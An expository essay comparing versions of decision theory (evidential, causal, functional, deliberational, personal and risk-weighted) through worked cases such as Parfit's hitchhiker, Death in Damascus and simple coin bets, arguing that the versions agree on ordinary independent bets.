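A functional theorist disagrees with causal and evidential theorists about a case of Derek Parfit's. A driver finds the agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once the agent has reached the city, paying does her no good and isn't evidence of anything good, so causal and evidential theorists would both keep the money. They can foresee this, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. The functional theorist pays, because she does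 not condition on having arrived when she evaluates the two outputs. If death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, "pay" is worth 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990, while "keep the money" is worth 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −$990,000.

Functional decision theory makes two changes at once, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023). It treats a twin's act as logically dependent on the agent's decision procedure. It also evaluates a whole rule for responding to observations without conditioning on the observation actually made, which they call updatelessness. Someone could adopt either change alone. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in one of them if he forecasts that the agent will take only that box on seeing the money there. An updateless causal theorist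 who saw the million would take only that box, but she would still defect against her twin. An agent who accepted only logical dependence would take both boxes and cooperate with her twin. MacDermott and colleagues think these cases matter for AI systems in particular, because other agents may be able to copy or inspect an AI system's code.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects mainly that the theory ignores the choice the agent actually faces. In his example, a blackmailer demands $1 from a man to keep quiet about an indiscretion that would ruin him. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the man is certain he will never face a similar situation again.

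Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, exposure would cost the man the equivalent of $1,000, and the blackmailer approaches 99.99 per cent of the people who would pay and 0.01 per cent of those who would refuse. An output of "pay" is then worth about −$1, and "refuse" is worth 0.0001 × (−1,000) = −$0.10. A functional theorist therefore refuses, even after receiving the demand, and loses $1,000 to save $1. Schwarz finds this insane, because the blackmailer has already made his demand and the man cannot choose to be someone who never received it.

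Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that agents who refuse seldom get such demands, just as agents who would pay the driver seldom die in the desert. Schwarz accepts that this might matter to an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime. He denies that it settles what a person already facing the demand should do, and he admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He also gives an example in which functional agents do not seem to gain even on average. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but thinks that his father faced the same choice and followed functional theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under functional theory he should have children, and he ends up with a worse life than a causal theorist would have in his place.

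Functional theory also has a technical problem. If the agent's function F returns "cooperate", it could not have returned "defect", any more than 6288 + 1048 could have had a different sum. To work out what would happen if F returned "defect", the theorist therefore has to suppose something mathematically false, and in standard logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. It would follow that the twin defects, and also that the twin cooperates. Schwarz knows of no good model for such suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have none and assume that the agent starts with a diagram of what depends on F. For identical twins, we can draw that diagram by hand and the formula gives definite numbers, but nobody has a general method for less obvious cases. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless evidential theory could probably be used instead, since it recommends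 nearly the same choices and requires only correlations.

### Choices that are still best once made

Causal theory has trouble when choosing an option is evidence that another option would be better. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, discusses the best-known example, an old story that Gibbard and Harper retold in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death will go to the city listed in his appointment book, which was written weeks ago using very accurate predictions of where people will be. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if the book lists the city he chooses.

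In the version that Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, analyses, survival is worth 10 and the journey costs 1:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Suppose the predictions are 99 per cent accurate. The evidential expected utility of staying is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and that of fleeing is 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.9. An evidential theorist stays, because he will probably meet Death in either city and staying avoids the journey.

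A causal theorist uses his plain credence that Death will be in Aleppo. Call it q:

V(stay) = 10q

V(flee) = 9(1 − q) − q = 9 − 10q

Fleeing is better if q is below 0.45, and staying is better if q is above it. But q depends on what the man expects to do. If he is almost sure that he will flee, q is close to 0.99 and he ought to stay. As he becomes more confident that he will stay, q drops towards 0.01 and he ought to flee.

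Jeffrey's requirement of ratifiability rules out choices that undermine themselves in this way. An act A is ratifiable if no other act looks better on the supposition that the agent has decided on A. If performing the act tells her nothing about the states beyond what her decision has told her, this means that, for every alternative B,

Σₛ P(s | decide on A) · u(A, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | decide on A) · u(B, s)

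In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. In Damascus, neither act is ratifiable, because given a decision to do either one, the other is worth more. Given a decision to flee, fleeing is worth −0.9 and staying is worth 9.9. Given a decision to stay, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing is worth 8.9.

Harper suggested that the man could leave the choice to chance. If travel costs nothing, tossing a fair coin is ratifiable, because a man who has decided to toss it thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city and so has no reason to prefer either. However, Weirich added to the story that Death would know about the coin and find the man wherever he went. Armendt also warns against "solving" a decision problem by giving the agent extra options.

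Skyrms approached the problem by treating deliberation as a process that takes time. The agent has credences about her own acts, and while she deliberates she becomes more confident that she will perform whichever act currently looks better. With two acts, the rate of change is proportional to the difference between them:

dP(A)/dt ∝ V(A) − V(B)

Her new credence about what she will do is evidence about the states, so she recalculates the expected utilities and revises again. For the man in Damascus, the figures at three points are:

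| Credence that he will flee | Credence that Death is in Aleppo | V(stay) | V(flee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.206 | 2.06 | 6.94 |
| 0.70 | 0.696 | 6.96 | 2.04 |
| 0.449 | 0.45 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

In the first row he leans further towards fleeing, and in the second he leans back. In the third the two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to revise his credences. If he revises in large steps, he may swing from one side to the other, but he will arrive at the same credences as long as the swings get smaller.

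According to Schwarz, Frank Arntzenius endorses this approach and Arif Ahmed calls it "deliberational decision theory". Joyce's 2012 version treats the results of the agent's calculations as evidence. When the agent calculates an act's expected utility, she conditions on the result, and she repeats this until further calculation leaves her credences unchanged. The man in Damascus may then choose either act. If he has a chance device with the right probabilities, using it is the only choice he would not want to change on learning he had made it.

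Deliberational theorists keep the causal formula but restrict which credences the agent may put into it. Armendt sees no need for an extra rule, because a rational choice should already rest on everything relevant that the agent believes when she makes it. He uses this point to answer a well-known counterexample by Andy Egan, in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She is confident of her aim, but she knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss.

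If Mary's credence that she would hit is 0.8, shooting has a causal expected utility of 6. Egan concluded that she should shoot according to causal theory, though he thought shooting was clearly irrational. Armendt answers that as Mary leans towards shooting, she will start to suspect that she has the lesion. If her credence in hitting drops to 0.3, shooting has a causal expected utility of −4, and by the same theory she should not shoot. Egan had applied advice based on her earlier beliefs to a choice she would make with later ones. This seems right, but it may not satisfy everyone who shares Egan's intuition, because deliberation of the kind Skyrms describes can settle where her credence in hitting is 0.5 and shooting is no worse than refraining.

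Simon Huttegger has developed a model of deliberation for evidential theorists, related to Eells's tickle defence, in which the agent learns about her own beliefs and desires as she deliberates, until her act is no longer evidence about the state. In Newcomb's problem she ends up taking both boxes, whatever path her conditional credences follow, but Khan shows that the path matters in Damascus. Suppose the man's credence in "Death in Aleppo" starts at 0.99 conditional on fleeing and 0.01 conditional on staying, and both figures move to their average of 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so he stays. A causal theorist who deliberates in Skyrms's way ends up with a tie.

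### A model of the agent herself

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often claim that one theory performs better than another without defining good performance. He restates the theories using structural equations, which statisticians use to represent causes and effects. For the smoking case, with G for the gene, A for smoking, Y for cancer and U for utility, the equations are

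G := f_G(ε_G)

A := f_A(G, ε_A)

Y := f_Y(G, A, ε_Y)

U := f_U(A, Y, ε_U)

Each line shows what determines the variable on the left. The ε terms stand for all influences the model does not name, and one complete set of their values, ε, represents one agent. To find what would happen if an agent smoked, we delete the equation for A and put "smokes" in place of A in the other equations. The agent's resulting utility is U(a, ε), where a is the act, and the average over the population is E(U(a)).

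An agent's beliefs about all this may be mistaken, so Sjölander writes m for her own model of the world. He then defines three rules for choosing a:

- Evidential theory maximises E(U | A = a; m).
- Causal theory maximises E(U(a); m).
- Personal decision theory, his own proposal, maximises E(U(a, ε) | ε; m).

An evidential agent considers how well off smokers are on average, and a causal agent considers how well off people would be on average if everyone smoked. A personal agent considers how well off she would be if she smoked.

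To compare the rules, Sjölander imagines a policymaker who can get the whole population to follow a decision theory d, and he measures d's performance by E(U(d)), the average utility that would result. He proves that personal theory is optimal on this measure if agents' models are correct about the quantities their theory tells them to maximise, and if the theory they follow affects their utility only through the acts it leads them to choose. A personal agent with a correct model knows exactly what each act would bring her and picks the best one, so no other theory could get her more utility. Since this is true of each agent, it is also true of the average.

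For example, suppose that 60 per cent of people would get a utility of 1 if they smoked and 0 if they didn't, and that the other 40 per cent would get the reverse. Causal agents would all smoke and average 0.6, while personal agents would each choose whichever option gave them 1 and so average 1.

The assumption about correct models is very strong, because it leaves a personal agent with no uncertainty about what her acts would bring her. The contrast with causal theory also depends on reading causal theory as a rule about population averages. But Lewis's weights are the agent's own credences about how things depend on her acts, so under his formula someone who knew she belonged to the 40 per cent would already abstain. Sjölander suspects that some theorists had a personal reading in mind, though he found no clear statement of it. His proposal therefore looks more like a precise formulation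 of one kind of causal theory than a rival to it.

The theorem does not cover Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect which decision theory an agent follows, since the theory then affects her utility through the prediction as well as through her act. Personal agents, like causal agents, take both boxes. Suppose that switching the population from evidential to causal theory would raise the probability of a two-boxing prediction by Δ. With the usual sums in the boxes, causal theory does better on Sjölander's measure only if Δ is below 0.001. Causal theorists can accept this result, since they already agree that someone who expects to meet the predictor has reason to become a one-boxer.

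### Adding up the utilities differently

All the rules so far multiply each utility by a probability and add up the results, so a 10 per cent chance of gaining 10 units of utility is worth exactly as much as a certain gain of 1. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility lets the agent value them differently. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, sets out her formula, which for an act with two possible outcomes becomes

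REU(A) = u_low + r(p) · (u_high − u_low)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome. The agent starts with the utility of the worse outcome, which is the least she can get, and adds the possible gain multiplied by r(p). The function r represents her attitude to risk. It never falls as p rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a gain with a probability of one half is multiplied by only a quarter, and the agent tends to favour safer acts. When there are more than two outcomes, she starts with the utility of the worst and adds each step up in utility, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that far.

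Wilkinson's example is a choice between certainly saving one person from drowning and spinning a roulette wheel for a 1/37 chance of saving 38 people, with nobody saved otherwise. If every life counts equally, the wheel has an expected utility of 38/37, or about 1.03, slightly more than the 1 from saving one person. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is 38/1369, or about 0.03, so the agent should save the one person.

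An ordinary expected utility maximiser might also save the one person if each further life added less utility than the one before. Buchak's rule allows caution even when utility is linear. It also permits a pattern of preferences, described by the economist Maurice Allais, that many people find reasonable but expected utility theory rules out.

The two-outcome formula can also be written as r(p) · u_high + (1 − r(p)) · u_low. In this form the weight on a state depends on whether the agent does better or worse in it. With r(p) = p², a state with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25 if it brings the better outcome and 0.75 if it brings the worse one.

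Wilkinson argues that in moral choices the question of risk is connected to the dispute between evidential and causal theory, even though the number p could be either an evidential or a causal probability. An evidentialist may think that very many people elsewhere face similar choices and tend to choose as she does. If she spins the wheel, that is evidence that many of them will spin too, and over enough spins the average is almost certain to be close to 38/37 lives. Even a risk-averse evidentialist should then prefer the wheel, given some conditions on her utilities and on r. The argument assumes that benefits to distant strangers count fully and that she should add them up, so it does not apply to someone who cares only about her own winnings. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon instead considers combining risk aversion with Skyrms's kind of deliberation.

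The versions described so far compare as follows:

| Version | What it changes | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's | The starting point | Weight each state by P(s) |
| Evidential | The weight | Weight each state by P(s ∣ A) |
| Causal | The weight | Weight each state by how likely it would be if the agent performed A |
| Functional | What the agent evaluates | Weight each state by P(s ∣ do(F = A)), without conditioning on observations |
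| Ratifiability | Which acts are eligible | Choose an act that still looks best given the decision to perform it |
| Deliberational | When the agent may act on the formula | Use causal weights after credences about one's own act have settled |
| Personal | The model behind the weights | Maximise one's own expected utility under an intervention, not the population's average |
| Risk-weighted | How utilities add up | With two outcomes, u_low + r(p) · (u_high − u_low) |

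## Why the versions agree about an ordinary bet

Someone who bets on a coin toss can usually ignore the differences between these versions. Yudkowsky and Soares want to show that functional theory does better than its rivals, but they also identify the cases in which it does no better. They write the expected utility of an act a in three ways, by conditioning on the act, by intervening on the act and by intervening on the output of the agent's decision function F. They then point out that

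E(V | a) = E(V | do(a)) = E(V | do(F = a))

if the act causes everything that it correlates with, leaving aside its link to F itself. The student's exam satisfies this condition if studying correlates with passing only because it helps. A bet on a coin toss also satisfies it, since accepting the bet has neither an effect on the coin nor a correlation with it.

Many discussions of bets take this agreement for granted. Beebee and Papineau (1997), in *Probability as a Guide to Life*, state it most directly. In their example, the agent wins £2 from Alma if a coin lands heads and loses £1 to her otherwise. The threshold for accepting is a credence in heads of 1/3, so an agent who thinks the coin is fair should accept, for an expected gain of 50p. Beebee and Papineau chose this kind of bet to avoid the dispute between causal and evidential theory. The result of the toss is causally and probabilistically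 independent of whether the agent accepts, and in such cases, they say, both theories make the choice depend on the agent's simple credence in heads.

In a footnote to *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) calls a betting arrangement "simple" if the agent regards the proposition she is betting on as independent of whether she accepts the bet. He sets causal decision theory aside as irrelevant to his purposes. A bet on the World Series is simple for most people, though it may not be for someone who is going to play in it.

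### The argument

Neither footnotes nor passing remarks amount to a proof that covers all the causal formulas. Reconstructed in full, the argument has four premises:

- Payoffs: accepting the bet wins the agent g if E is true and loses her l if E is false, declining leaves her with 0, and she cares about nothing else that depends on her choice.
- Evidential independence: P(E | accept) = P(E).
- Causal independence: she is certain that accepting has no influence on whether E is true.
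- Weights: the versions multiply the same utilities by weights that add up to 1, and they differ only in those weights.

It follows that every such version gives accepting the same value,

V(accept) = P(E) · g − (1 − P(E)) · l

and gives declining a value of 0. They therefore all recommend the same choice.

Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, supports the premise about weights. He argues that evidential and causal theorists disagree about how an agent should suppose that she performs an act, not about value. He requires every acceptable way of supposing it to produce a set of probabilities. The remaining step is to show that each version's weight on E equals P(E).

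For Savage's version there is nothing to prove, because his weight is P(E) by definition.

Jeffrey's weight is P(E | accept), which equals P(E) because E is evidentially independent of accepting. If the agent is certain that she will decline, P(accept) is 0 and the usual definition of conditional credence leaves P(E | accept) undefined. Joyce suggests that evidentialists adopt a more general kind of conditional probability, which is defined even for acts that the agent is sure she will not perform.

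For imaging, the proof relies on what Fusco calls the Constraint on Imaging: if the agent is certain that a state is causally independent of her acts, imaging on an act leaves her credence in that state unchanged. For example, if she is betting on the score of last night's match, the nearest world where she accepts the bet has the same score as the world where she declines it, so imaging moves credence only between worlds that agree about E. Interventions give the same result, because removing the arrow into her choice makes no difference to anything her choice does not affect.

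Fusco's constraint rules out hunches like the one on which Lewis and Sobel differed, where the agent's credence in heads differs from the chance she is certain heads has. The argument therefore applies only to agents without them.

Lewis's version needs a further condition. His weight on E is

w(E, accept) = Σ_K P(K) · P(E | accept and K)

where K ranges over the dependency hypotheses. The condition is that, given any one of these hypotheses, accepting carries no further news about E:

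P(E | accept and K) = P(E | K)

The sum then becomes Σ_K P(K) · P(E | K), which is just P(E).

Beebee and Papineau have an example that fits this formula. A machine builds one of two kinds of device at random, with an even chance of each. One kind prints "heads" with a chance of 0.8, and the other with a chance of 0.2. The agent doesn't know which kind she is facing when Alma offers her £2 to £1 on "heads". If the device favours heads, the bet is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = £1.40. If it is the other kind, the bet is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −£0.40. The average is 50p, as it was for the fair coin. The extra condition here is that, given the kind of device, the agent's accepting the bet is no further evidence about what it will print. Evidential independence does not guarantee this, because accepting might be evidence both about which device she faces and about what that device will print, and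 the two effects might cancel out.

Stalnaker's weight is P(accept □→ E). Joyce reports that Gibbard proved Savage's expected utility equals causal expected utility under two conditions. First, the agent must be certain, given each state, about everything good or bad that would accompany her acts. Second, she must be certain that "if I were to accept, E would be true" is equivalent to E, and likewise for every other act. She then has the same credence in the counterfactual as in E, so the weight is again P(E).

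A functional theorist gets the same figure as long as E does not depend on her decision function in some other way, such as through a prediction of what she will do. Requiring the decision to be ratifiable, or deliberation to be settled, also makes no difference, because deciding to accept gives the agent no evidence about E. Her credence in E stays the same, so the decision looks as good afterwards as it did before.

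### Would the coin have landed the same way?

Many bets are on events that have not happened yet. If an agent declines a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, it is natural to think that she would have won if she had accepted, but this is surprisingly controversial.

Phillips (2011), in *Stuck in the closet*, discusses a poker player, Doyle, who folds the three and five of clubs. An indeterministic card generator, unaffected by his folding, then deals the ace, two and four of clubs. Doyle regrets folding because he thinks he would have won if he had stayed in. Arif Ahmed had defended this thought by arguing that folding was causally irrelevant to the cards, so it made no difference to them, and the same cards would have come up anyway.

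Phillips replies that this is convincing only if we tacitly assume determinism. In a deterministic world, the same laws and causes guarantee the same cards. If the process is indeterministic, nothing guarantees this, and a different hand might have come up if Doyle had bet. Phillips thinks that people who feel sure the cards would have been the same have not fully given up a deterministic picture.

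Nobody needs to resolve this to evaluate Alma's bet. Suppose Phillips is right that a fair coin might land differently depending on whether she accepts. There are then four possibilities: the coin would land heads either way, heads only if she accepted, heads only if she declined, or tails either way. If she gives each a credence of 1/4, her credence that it would land heads if she accepted is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If Ahmed is right, only "heads either way" and "tails either way" remain. She gives each a credence of 1/2, so her credence that the coin would land heads if she accepted is still 1/2. The bet is worth 50p in both cases.

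The dispute does affect how we should define causal independence. Dorst reports in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that Gibbard and Harper define a state S as causally independent of the choice between A and B if and only if (A □→ S) ↔ (B □→ S). On Phillips's view, an indeterministic coin can fail this test even though betting has no influence on it, because it might land heads if she accepted and tails if she declined. It is safer to require only that accepting does not change the chance of heads. Gibbard's equivalence between E and the counterfactual is then sufficient for the versions to agree, but stronger than necessary.

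It makes no difference if the coin has already landed. Beebee and Papineau imagine that Alma tosses it and covers it with her hand. The chance of heads is now either 0 or 1, but someone who has not looked should still act on a probability of one half. What would have happened if the agent had chosen differently matters only if she cares about it. If she would suffer, as Doyle does, from believing that she had thrown away a winning hand, her regret is part of the outcomes, and the premise about payoffs is false.

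### How much dependence the verdict can survive

The versions can recommend the same choice even without exact independence. Accepting the bet is worth w · (g + l) − l, where w is the weight on E, so the versions agree on whether to accept whenever all their weights are on the same side of l/(g + l). Alma's bet is worth 3w − 1 pounds. If the evidential weight on heads were 0.45 and the causal weight 0.5, the two theories would value the bet at 35p and 50p, but both would recommend accepting it.

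Whether a small correlation between accepting a bet and E matters depends on the terms of the bet. Someone whose credence in E is 0.5 should accept Alma's bet even if accepting is slight evidence against E, because 0.5 is well above the threshold of 1/3. If Alma instead offered £1.05 against £1, the threshold would be about 0.488, and a small correlation could lead evidential and causal theorists to opposite choices.

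There is also a limit on how far the weights can differ. Joyce requires that, when an agent supposes that she performs an act, the probability she gives to E must be at least her present credence that she will perform the act and E is true. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that she will accept Alma's bet, with a credence of 0.45 in "I accept and it lands heads" and 0.45 in "I accept and it lands tails". The weights on heads and tails must then each be at least 0.45, so the weight on heads must be between 0.45 and 0.55. This whole range is above 1/3, so any version that satisfies Joyce's requirement will recommend accepting, whatever the agent thinks her accepting would cause or indicate.

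The same reasoning shows that no two of these weights can differ by more than her credence that she will decline. So if she is almost certain to accept, the versions nearly agree about what accepting is worth. If she is almost certain to decline, the limit is too loose to be useful.

### Bets that pay the same in every state

Some packages of bets have the same value on every version even if neither kind of independence holds. Suppose that an act pays an amount c in every state. Then

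V(A) = Σₛ w(s, A) · c = c · Σₛ w(s, A) = c

because the weights add up to 1, whatever they are.

Elga's article is built on a package of two bets like these. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. On its own, Bet A is worth accepting if the weight on H is below 0.6, and Bet B if it is above 0.4. Someone who takes both gains $5 whether or not H is true, so the package is worth $5 to an evidentialist or a causal theorist, even if H is about the agent's own betting.

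Elga uses these bets to argue against imprecise credences. He imagines someone whose credence in H is the interval from 10 to 80 per cent. Many proposed rules would allow her to reject Bet A and then reject Bet B, which leaves her $5 worse off than if she had accepted both. Elga finds this absurd, since she knows in advance that both offers are coming and that her opinion about H will not change. An agent with a precise credence in H cannot make this mistake if the bets are simple, because she would reject Bet A only if her credence were above 0.6 and Bet B only if that same credence were below 0.4.

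If the bets are not simple, she might use a different weight for each. Suppose that accepting Bet A alone would be evidence for H, giving H an evidential weight of 0.7, and accepting Bet B alone would be evidence against H, giving it a weight of 0.3. Each bet on its own then has an evidential expected utility of 0.3 × 15 − 0.7 × 10 = −$2.50. An evidentialist could therefore reject each bet on its own, yet value the package at $5. The versions can disagree about the individual bets even though they must agree about a package that she accepts or declines as a whole.

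The result also applies to losses. Every version values buying the pair of 51-cent tickets, one on a proposition and one on its negation, at −$0.02, and recommends refusing them as a single package. The versions can disagree about Dutch books only when the bets are offered separately.

For the versions to agree, each act's payoff has to be the same in every state. A constant advantage of one act over another, like the extra $1,000 for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, is not enough.

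### When the bet affects the proposition, or is evidence about it

Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, collect cases in which a bet interferes with the proposition it concerns. They argue against the view that an agent's credence just is the rate at which she would both buy and sell bets. Ramsey had noticed the difficulty in 1926. He compared offering someone a bet to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge, which can disturb the field.

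One of their examples is a person who is fairly confident that she will fall asleep tonight. Suppose that her credence is 0.9, but that it would drop to 0.3 if she bet on falling asleep, only because trying to sleep might keep her awake. She should not pay 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if she falls asleep, since it would be worth only 30p to her. An evidentialist and a causal theorist will agree about this, because the bet correlates with sleeplessness only by causing it, which is the wider condition that Yudkowsky and Soares gave. When a bet affects its own outcome in this way, the most she should pay can therefore differ from what her credence before betting would suggest, but the two theories still agree on the price.

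Bets on one's own acts interfere even more. Wolfgang Spohn pointed out that an agent who can make a proposition true will accept a bet on it if the net gain is large enough, whatever the odds. Suppose she would rather stay in than go for a run, and the difference is worth £5 to her. A ticket that costs £8 and returns £10 if she runs offers a gain of only £2, so she will not buy it. But if the ticket costs £80 and returns £100, she will buy it and run. The betting quotient is 0.8 in both cases. For an ordinary bet only the ratio of loss to gain matters, but here the amounts also matter because the bet gives her a reason to act. Rabinowicz and Eriksson add that if the gain is large enough, she need not be certain she would go through with the run, as long as it is sufficiently likely.

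Accepting a bet can also be evidence about a proposition without affecting it. Suppose someone is confident that she is not a gambler, but accepting a bet on that would suggest that she is one. Her credence that she is not a gambler is 0.9, but only 0.6 conditional on accepting. The bet wins $10 or loses $30, so the threshold is 0.75. A causal theorist values it at 9 − 3 = $6 and accepts. An evidentialist values it at 6 − 12 = −$6 and declines. If the bet were $10 against $10, the threshold would be 0.5 and both would accept, as the tolerance result implies.

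Rabinowicz and Eriksson acknowledge that this example counts against the betting interpretation only if evidential theory is correct, since a causal theorist would bet according to her unconditional credence. They add that an agent can often notice which way she is leaning while she deliberates. As with Mary and her brain lesion, the woman's unconditional credence could then drop before she chooses. If it dropped to 0.6, a causal theorist in her position would decline the bet too.

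It might seem that if accepting a bet is no evidence at all about E, it cannot influence E either. But influence and evidence can cancel out. Rees (2010), in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, mentions a snooker player with a credence of 0.2 that she will pot a ball. She might still refuse to stake £1,000 on it at odds of 4 to 1, because having so much money on the shot could affect her play, for better or worse. Suppose that money on the shot helps a certain player to concentrate, but that she tends to bet when she is off form, without realising it. Her chances of potting the ball are:

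| | On form | Off form |
|---|---|---|
| Bets | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Doesn't bet | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The player thinks she is equally likely to be on or off form. Her credence that she is off form is 0.75 conditional on betting and 0.25 conditional on not betting. If she bets, her chance of potting the ball is 0.8 on form and 0.4 off form, in each case 0.2 higher than if she doesn't bet. Her credence that she will pot the ball is therefore 0.5 conditional on either choice, so betting is no evidence about the shot. The causal calculation instead uses her unconditional credences about her form, which gives success a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 if she bets. A bet that wins £9 or loses £11 has a positive expected value only if the weight on success is above 0.55. Its evidential value is therefore 4.50 − 5.50 = −£1, and its causal value is 5.40 − 4.40 = £1.

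The four combinations are:

| | Accepting has no influence on E | Accepting influences E |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting is no evidence about E | The versions agree (a coin toss) | They can disagree (the snooker player) |
| Accepting is evidence about E | They can disagree ("I am not a gambler") | They agree if the influence explains all of the evidence (falling asleep), but otherwise can disagree |

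In the lower right-hand cell, "the versions" are the evidential and causal ones. We can apply Savage's formula to the sleeper only after describing her states so that they do not depend on the bet. The Rolex example also belongs in that cell. Influence and evidence point in opposite directions in that example, and the two theories could disagree sharply about a bet with the same structure.

### When the offer is evidence

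Being offered a bet can change what an agent believes. If a stranger proposes a bet on a horse race, he may know something about the horses. Suppose the agent's credence that a certain horse will win was 0.5, and the offer lowers it to 0.3. A ticket costs £4 and returns £10 if the horse wins, so she should want it only if her credence is above 0.4. She would have wanted the ticket before the offer, but now she doesn't.

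This has nothing to do with the choice between evidential and causal theory. She learned about the offer before choosing, so any plain or conditional credence that she uses now should already take it into account. Accepting gives her no further evidence about the horse and has no effect on it, so P(E | accept) and the causal weights are all 0.3. A functional theorist does not condition on observations, but she will reach the same verdict by evaluating the rule "accept if offered". The rule makes a difference only in the states where she gets the offer, and the horse has a probability of 0.3 in those states. (This assumes that the stranger did not base his offer on a prediction of her response.)

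Rabinowicz and Eriksson separate the two effects in their condition for accepting a bet. On the causal view, an agent should buy a bet on E if

price / stake ≤ P(bet on E □→ E | opportunity to bet on E)

The condition after the vertical bar accounts for what she learns from having the opportunity to bet, while the counterfactual accounts for what placing the bet would cause. The right-hand side reduces to P(E) if the opportunity tells her nothing about E and the bet does not affect E.

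Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb argue that such offers do not threaten the betting interpretation, because the agent's price matches her credence after hearing the offer. Rabinowicz and Eriksson object that the bet was supposed to measure her credence before she heard it. Both points seem right, but only Bradley and Leitgeb's bears on whether the versions agree. Rees concludes from the same problem that an agent who expects to meet well-informed bookies should refuse to bet on either side at odds within some range around her credence.

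In some cases the offer doesn't change her credence, but she should still refuse to bet at the price that matches it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson describe a bookie who tells her which side of the bet she must take only after she has agreed to bet. Suppose her credence in E is 0.5, and the ticket costs 50p and returns £1 if her side wins. If the bookie knows whether E is true, he will choose the side on which she loses 50p. If he doesn't know, her expected gain is zero. If her credence that he knows is 0.4, she should value the deal at −20p. Evidential and causal theorists will agree about this too, provided that her accepting the deal is not evidence about what he knows.

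Bradley and Leitgeb's example, "Forgery", concerns a fair coin and a bookie who will secretly switch all the money for fakes if the coin lands heads. The agent's credence in heads is one half, but she should not bet on heads at even odds, because she can lose real money but win only fakes. Rees mentions real bets with a similar defect. The bookmaker William Hill reportedly took £119 in bets that the Large Hadron Collider would end the world. Nobody could have collected the winnings, so such a bet isn't worth taking for someone who only wants money, whatever weight they put on the end of the world. In both examples the real payoffs differ from those printed on the ticket, and the versions agree once we use the real ones.

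Authors disagree about how common these problems are. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz calls a proposition "stable" if, by the agent's credences, it is probabilistically independent of her buying or selling any particular bets. He thinks only a small and special class of propositions are unstable. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, replying to a similar suggestion, say that an offer could in principle be evidence about any proposition. They are right when bets are used to measure credences, since any bookie might know more than the agent. But Schwarz's estimate seems closer to the truth for an agent who has already heard the offer and only has to decide whether to accept it, because her decision will rarely give her further evidence about a horse, a coin or the weather.

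### Why risk-weighted utility is an exception

Buchak's rule does not satisfy the premise about weights. A risk-weighted agent multiplies the possible gain by r(p), so independence fixes the probability p without fixing the value of the bet. Take Alma's bet on a fair coin, with r(p) = p². The worse outcome is a loss of £1, and the better outcome is £3 above it, so

REU(accept) = −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25

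The agent declines a bet that every ordinary version recommends. She would accept it only if p² were greater than 1/3, which requires a credence in heads above about 0.577.

This disagreement is about risk, not causation or evidence. If both kinds of independence hold, an evidentialist and a causal theorist with the same function r will put the same p into Buchak's formula and get the same answer. They will also agree with everyone else about a package that pays the same in every state, because its better and worse outcomes are equal and there is no gain for r to shrink. With a credence of 0.5 in H and r(0.5) = 0.25, each of Elga's bets alone has a risk-weighted value of −$10 + 0.25 × $25 = −$3.75, but the two together are still worth $5.

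## Betting puzzles on which the versions agree

Philosophers have built several puzzles out of bets on coins, lotteries and the weather. Accepting such a bet normally neither affects whether it wins nor provides evidence about whether it will, so evidential and causal theorists give its outcomes the same weights. The puzzles arise on both theories because their difficulties come from vague beliefs, caution or infinite sums. In the cases below, the agent makes a single decision about which bets in a set to accept, unless otherwise stated.

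### Two bets on rain

Take Elga's two bets again, and let H be the proposition that it will rain tomorrow. If the agent's credence in rain is p, her four options are worth:

| Option | Rain | No rain | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Bet A only | −$10 | $15 | 15 − 25p |
| Bet B only | $15 | −$10 | 25p − 10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | 5 |

She should take only Bet A if p is below 0.4, both bets if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and only Bet B if it is above 0.6. No precise credence makes it best to refuse both, whether she is an evidentialist or a causal theorist.

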